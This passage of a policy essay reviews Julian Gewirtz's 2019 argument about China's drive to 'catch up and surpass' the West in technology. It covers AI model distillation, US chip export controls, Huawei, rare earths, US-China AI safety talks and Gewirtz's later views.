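The other half of that headline concerns copying. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but American labs forbid competitors to do it with theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Anthropic is a competitor,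 and the amount of traffic doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from it. But the reported effect of later countermeasures suggests that copying mattered. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the computing restrictions, were delaying Z.ai's next flagship model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the practices these measures targeted as tactics that Chinese developers had "long relied on."

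This brings back the distinction between catching up and surpassing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through means such as distillation and smuggled chips. If American companies slowed down, Chinese labs would soon catch up and move ahead if they depend mostly on themselves, but would slow down too if they depend mostly on American models, because they would have less to copy.

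Nobody knows how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation and how much from original work. DeepSeek has published real improvements in model design, so the Chinese models are not mere copies. A lab can distill some answers from other models while inventing better methods for everything else.

Computing power has fairly clearly limited Chinese AI more than data has. Data did matter, but in a way that Gewirtz didn't anticipate. The data worth stealing turned out to be the answers of stronger American models, and Chinese citizens' records were no substitute for them. Those answers are valuable partly because an American lab has already done the computing needed to produce them.

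### Huawei, Made in China 2025 and the size of the economy

Gewirtz wrote that Huawei was "leading the pack" in 5G, the wireless standard then about to spread around the world. Huawei still leads, although the United States and several of its allies have shut it out of their networks. It is the largest maker of telecommunications equipment, with around 30% of world sales. Its total revenue fell from a record 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, after it lost access to the best chips, but had recovered to about 880 billion by 2025. It now designs the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips.

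Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan to strengthen domestic firms in ten advanced sectors, had produced mixed results by its target year. Officials stopped mentioning the plan in order to please the Americans, but it survived, as Gewirtz predicted. Its best result is in cars. About half of new cars sold in China are now electric or plug-in hybrids, and in 2025 the Chinese company BYD passed Tesla in sales of fully electric cars. In robotics, Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from about 28% to 57% in the decade to 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

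China did worse in chips. The plan's widely quoted goal was for China to supply 70% of its own chips by 2025, but the research firm TechInsights put the share at less than a quarter in 2023. The passenger jet that China began developing in the 2000s has carried paying customers since 2023, but its engines come from an American-French joint venture.

Bioengineering offers perhaps the best example of China surpassing its rivals through invention. In 2024 the Chinese company Akeso reported a trial in which its lung cancer drug held off the disease for a median of 11 months, compared with about six for Keytruda, the best-selling drug of the American company Merck. The trial took place only in China, so it doesn't establish how well the drug would work elsewhere.

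The forecast about GDP looks much less safe than it did. Gewirtz expected China to become the world's largest economy well before 2049, barring a major crisis. At market exchange rates China's GDP was about two thirds of America's in 2019. It rose to roughly three quarters in 2021 and then fell back, to a little under two thirds in 2025, as a property slump and falling prices held down growth in China while inflation and a strong dollar raised the American figure. To draw level by 2040, China's economy would have to grow about three percentage points a year faster than America's in dollar terms. To do it by 2049 would take about two. That could still happen, but it is no longer the default. (If one adjusts for the lower cost of living in China, its economy has been the larger one since the mid-2010s.)

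### Waste, and a different race

Critics of Chinese industrial policy say it wastes enormous amounts of money. Gewirtz agrees that it has led to "waste and massive oversupply," and that officials find it hard to support researchers and small firms without interfering. But he replies that Chinese leaders have shown "persistence and ingenuity" in dealing with such problems, and have a record of making the hype real.

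Electric cars fit that reply quite well. Subsidies produced far too many carmakers and a brutal price war, but they also produced BYD. But a government that keeps trying in enough industries will have some successes, and counting them doesn't tell us what the failures cost. Hongxin, a chip company in Wuhan, planned a project worth 128 billion yuan and collapsed without going into production. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao (2025), in the International Monetary Fund paper *Industrial Policy in China*, estimated that the country's industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP a year and lowers productivity by 1.2%. So persistence may help China take the lead in particular technologies while slowing the growth that Gewirtz also expected. His reply about whether the party will give up doesn't answer the critics' main question, which is whether the policy is worth its cost.

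Another objection is that these scores measure a race China isn't mainly trying to win. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly everything. If he is right, Beijing could be satisfied with models several months behind, provided that Chinese firms make more use of them than American firms make of better ones.

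This is a serious problem for the reading of ganchao as a plan to build the best model, although Gewirtz never quite says it is one. However, the point probably understates China's ambition. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is pursuing general intelligence, whatever the planners want. Cheap open-weight models are well suited to spreading AI, since a hospital can run one on its own machines. But running AI across a whole economy takes a great deal of computing power, as building the best model does, so a shortage of chips would hold China back in both.

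## What the essay advised Washington to do, and how it was received

American policy is one reason China is short of chips. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules in each of the next two years. Export controls like these became the main American tool in the technology contest with China. Gewirtz's essay never recommends them, but it does predict how China would react to them.

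### The predicted reaction

Gewirtz writes that if China's rulers feel their technological rise is under threat, they will probably react "more forcefully and uncompromisingly" than policymakers expect, because the ambition is so deeply rooted. This argument also assumes that people won't bargain over a long-held goal. The party's own history makes that doubtful, since Zhu Rongji shelved chip plants and airliners without abandoning the goal of catching up.

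The essay's only evidence is China's response to the American campaign against Huawei. That response was forceful, but it was also an exchange of detainees. China detained two Canadians nine days after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, and freed them within hours of her release in 2021.

China's early response to the 2022 chip controls was milder and slower than a reader of the essay would probably have expected. China complained to the World Trade Organization that December. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the American firm Micron's memory chips, and that summer it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned sales of both metals to the United States in December 2024, a day after another round of American controls.

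Events in 2025 fit the prediction much better. In April, two days after Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. China accounts for about 90% of rare earth production, according to the China scholar Rush Doshi in *China as a Manufacturing Superpower* (2025). Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week. In October China announced much broader rules, claiming authority even over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of their value. Washington seems to have been unprepared for this, as Gewirtz had warned.

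But most of it looks like ordinary bargaining. China imposed the April measures in response to tariffs on goods of every kind, not to a threat to Chinese technology in particular. China also appears to have held up rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, in a dispute over a fishing captain. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year, while the United States suspended a recent extension of its export blacklist and cut some tariffs. China had already used rare earths to get some relief on chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip were part of a deal over magnets.

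The best evidence for something deeper is that China mostly didn't buy the H200, a better chip whose sale Trump later allowed. In November 2026 his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described "a paucity of orders" from China, which was trying to build its own chips instead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China is short of computing power, so it wasn't just haggling over price when it passed up the best chips on offer. But its reason needn't be ideological. Washington had blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, so any prudent buyer would worry about relying on the next chip.

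Gewirtz's follow-up, *China Thinks America Is Losing* (2020), suggests that the most important reaction was inside China. He argued that Trump's trade war and technology bans had pushed Chinese leaders to speed up their drive for independence. One economist with ties to the party elite told Gewirtz that he and many colleagues had at first welcomed the trade war because they hoped it would revive market reform. Xi built up state-owned firms instead. Such a response is harder to reverse through negotiation than a licensing rule, and it fits the newspaper evidence that threats from abroad turned China toward self-reliance.

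### Investment, laboratories and research

Gewirtz wanted rules for a race that was already under way to keep it fair and "at least somewhat bounded." His most concrete proposal was to examine Chinese investments in American companies well beyond the usual reach of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign purchases.

Washington did most of this. Congress had widened the committee's powers in 2018, and the full rules took effect in February 2020. The government later went beyond the essay's advice and began to regulate American investment in China. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have banned some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and required investors to report others. Congress wrote a broader version of these rules into law in December 2025.

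Before that law passed, Doshi testified that large gaps remained. He wanted the outbound rules to cover biotechnology and CFIUS to review passive stakes. He also described a loophole. The requirement to notify CFIUS in advance covers only export-controlled technology, so a Chinese investor could buy into a company with other sensitive technology, transfer the know-how and tell the committee afterward, when it would be too late to do much.

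The essay also called for scrutiny of American labs in China and Chinese labs in America. Some American companies have since closed their labs in China, leaving fewer to scrutinize. IBM closed its research operation there in 2024 and Amazon closed its AI lab in Shanghai in 2025, probably for commercial reasons as well as political ones. China now also worries about its own technology going abroad. According to a July 2026 *Financial Times* headline, listed in the Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China* (2026), Beijing is asking companies how to stop the West from acquiring advanced Chinese technology and start-ups.

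Gewirtz recommended that Washington help universities with research partnerships. Universities eventually got some of that help, but only after the Justice Department had begun prosecuting academics under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. It charged a number of them, often for hiding Chinese ties rather than for spying, and several of the cases failed. In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $67 million over five years to a center that helps researchers judge the security risks of their work. That December the United States and China renewed their science agreement, now limited to basic research.

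Washington has mostly ignored his advice to treat sectors led by private firms differently from those the state dominates. The chip rules depend largely on how powerful a chip is. The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" has included Tencent, a private company best known for games and messaging, since January 2025. Doshi gives a reason to distrust the distinction. He doubts that safeguards agreed with Chinese investors would work, given civil-military fusion. The essay itself makes the line hard to draw, and suggests that American officials can't learn very much from ownership alone. Gewirtz says that private companies served the national goal of catching up, and that Huawei's work helps the party whether or not the state has compromised the firm.

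### Talks on common rules

Gewirtz wanted negotiations on emerging technologies to begin "as soon as possible." The first official U.S.-China talks on AI took place nearly five years later, in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first real commitment of the kind Gewirtz had in mind, but it was only a sentence in the two governments' summaries of a meeting, with no way to check compliance.

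AI safety played little visible part in the 2025 Busan meeting, but it came up at three summits in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start official talks on it, the first of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September, they agreed in Washington on a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," named after the administration's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. However, according to *US and China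 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

The broadest promise came in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. AsiaOne quotes Bessent giving two versions of it in one sentence, saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions." The first, broader version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might not cover most military uses of AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

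The essay cites agreements with the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can do this, but it doesn't say which ones. A close precedent for the incident channel is a 1971 agreement in which each superpower promised to tell the other immediately about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement relied on a direct line of communication and honest reporting. The 1972 missile limits also depended on each side being able to count the other's launchers by satellite, which isn't possible with trained AI models.

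A Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as another possible model. Under that treaty, inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and detectable. Advanced chips are probably the nearest equivalent in AI, but tracking them would need cooperation from China, which increasingly wants to make its own. So the Cold War record supports Gewirtz's hopes for warnings and crisis talks more than it supports hopes of limiting the technology itself.

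### A council, and money at home

The essay proposed turning the White House science office into a National Emerging Technology Council to prepare for such negotiations. The new council would overlap with the security and economic policy councils, and bring technical experts into decisions at home and talks abroad. Biden gave his science adviser a seat in the cabinet. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress proposed a similar Technology Competitiveness Council. Neither step seems to have produced a body with the authority Gewirtz wanted.

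Gewirtz mainly recommended spending heavily at home. He warned that Washington "must not view countering China's technological advancement as a substitute" for that. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 came closest to following this advice. It provided about $52.7 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion in incentives for building factories, and authorized a large increase in research funding, which Congress still had to appropriate. The act authorized $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. Trump then asked to cut the agency to $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress refused and gave it $8.75 billion, which was still less than in 2024.

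The chip money is small compared with China's spending. Doshi estimates that Beijing supports its industries with at least $400 billion a year. But China wastes a good deal of this money, so matching it isn't obviously wise. Gewirtz had also tentatively suggested investing directly in private companies, and in August 2025 the U.S. government took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

Immigration policy went the other way. The House of Representatives had voted to exempt foreigners with science doctorates from limits on permanent residence, but the final CHIPS Act omitted the exemption. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States.

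### Tighter controls, or fewer

Advocates of containment think Gewirtz's program leaves China too much room. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn made an early form of this case in one of the Brookings papers introduced by Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues in *Global China* (2020). They wanted China to remain reliant on democracies for advanced chips, and urged the United States to restrict chipmaking machines together with Japan and the Netherlands. Washington adopted much of this approach in 2022, and the two allies announced restrictions in 2023.

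Later articles have broadened the case. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) describes a pattern in which Beijing steals technology, subsidizes its own producers, shuts out foreign ones and then floods world markets, and argues that America can't let this happen in AI. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) makes the more modest argument that the controls slow China's chip industry without destroying it, and so protect an American military advantage.

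Advocates of containment can use Gewirtz's history to support their case. If China will pursue technological independence whatever Washington does, provoking it does little harm and every year of delay is a gain. To argue for restraint, Gewirtz has to show that China's ambition is both deep and sensitive to pressure, so that threats intensify it. The evidence on self-reliance does suggest this, but the essay makes a simpler claim.

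Critics of the export controls think they have backfired. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that Biden's limits on chip sales may well have pushed Chinese firms to innovate more instead of holding them back. Chinese commentators made much the same argument before the Washington summit, according to Asia Times (2026). Lawfare adds that export controls can't affect China's domestic incentives, such as the vouchers Beijing's city government gives AI developers to help pay for computing.

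The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls tightened. Other tests support a larger remaining gap of four to eight months. More importantly, the timing can't show that the controls failed, since the gap might have closed altogether without them.

The controls may well both hold back Chinese AI now and guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, which will matter more later. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much a few years' lead in AI is worth and what the United States does with the time. People who expect AI to transform military power within a few years will value delay highly. Those who want more cooperation tend to doubt that the race has an end. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race serves the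 technology executives who promote it.

### Who took up the essay

*Majalla* reprinted Gewirtz's essay in full. The description of his 2020 Wilson Center project on the same theme is slightly more skeptical: Xi has "deployed this history to advance his objectives." This wording suggests that Xi may be using the slogan as well as inheriting it. None of the three books listed in Gewirtz's later biographies is a history of ganchao.

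Similar language soon appeared in Washington. In April 2020, Chhabra and three colleagues, including Doshi, wrote that the party's wish to "catch up with and surpass" the West was "hardly new," and traced it from Mao to Xi. They don't mention Gewirtz. Three months later, Doshi told a Senate subcommittee that China's leaders had long used the phrase to describe their technological ambitions. He cites the *Foreign Affairs* essay in the sixth note of his written testimony, *The United States, China, and the Contest for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020). He attaches the note to his next sentence, where he says that some Chinese commentators now think the goal achievable, but the essay is a better source for the phrase.

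So at least one influential specialist had read Gewirtz by July 2020. That doesn't mean the essay shaped the Brookings overview or gave Doshi the idea, since the phrase is a party slogan that anyone who reads party documents will come across. When Doshi used it before a House committee in February 2025, he cited his own book, *The Long Game*. One footnote is also poor evidence of how widely officials read the essay or what its critics thought of it.

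### Gewirtz in government and after

Gewirtz spent four years in the Biden administration, where Doshi also served. At the State Department he was deputy China coordinator and managed a global team of diplomats and analysts, according to ChinaFile. At the White House he led the China team and advised the principal deputy national security adviser. He held these senior jobs during the years of the chip controls and the Geneva talks, but ChinaFile does not credit him with any particular policy. He joined Columbia University in July 2025, as the Institute of Global Politics announced in *Julian Gewirtz and Zongyuan (Zoe) Liu Join Columbia SIPA* (2025).

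Gewirtz's views had begun to shift before he took office. The 2019 essay stresses how entrenched China's ambition is, but a year later he attacked the "faddish but inaccurate notion" that China doesn't respond to pressure and incentives. He also gave allies a large role, which the earlier essay had not. He argued that the United States and its partners should use their joint economic power to punish theft, and should leave supply chains that make them dangerously dependent on China. He also warned that America would have much less leverage over a China that needed nothing from it.

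By 2026 leverage had become Gewirtz's main subject. In the interview *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* (Schneider and Chow, 2026), he said that China had put the United States "on the back foot" with critical minerals and other pressure. He argued that a choke point is worth little to a government that lacks the political will to keep using it, and gave as examples Trump's tariffs and, potentially, Trump's loosening of chip controls. He therefore seems to value those controls, or at least to dislike giving them up for little in return, whereas in the 2019 essay he was mostly worried about an all-out rivalry.

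Gewirtz did not want escalation for its own sake. He told Schneider that a calmer period could serve the United States well if Washington used it to build up its strengths at home and abroad. He thought Trump was doing the opposite, citing the war in Iran, which had alienated partners and used up munitions, and the administration's public fight with Anthropic, which he called the owner of the world's best AI models. The Wire China had summed up his view similarly in 2025, when he defended Biden's approach and said Beijing was content to watch the United States dismantle its own sources of strength.
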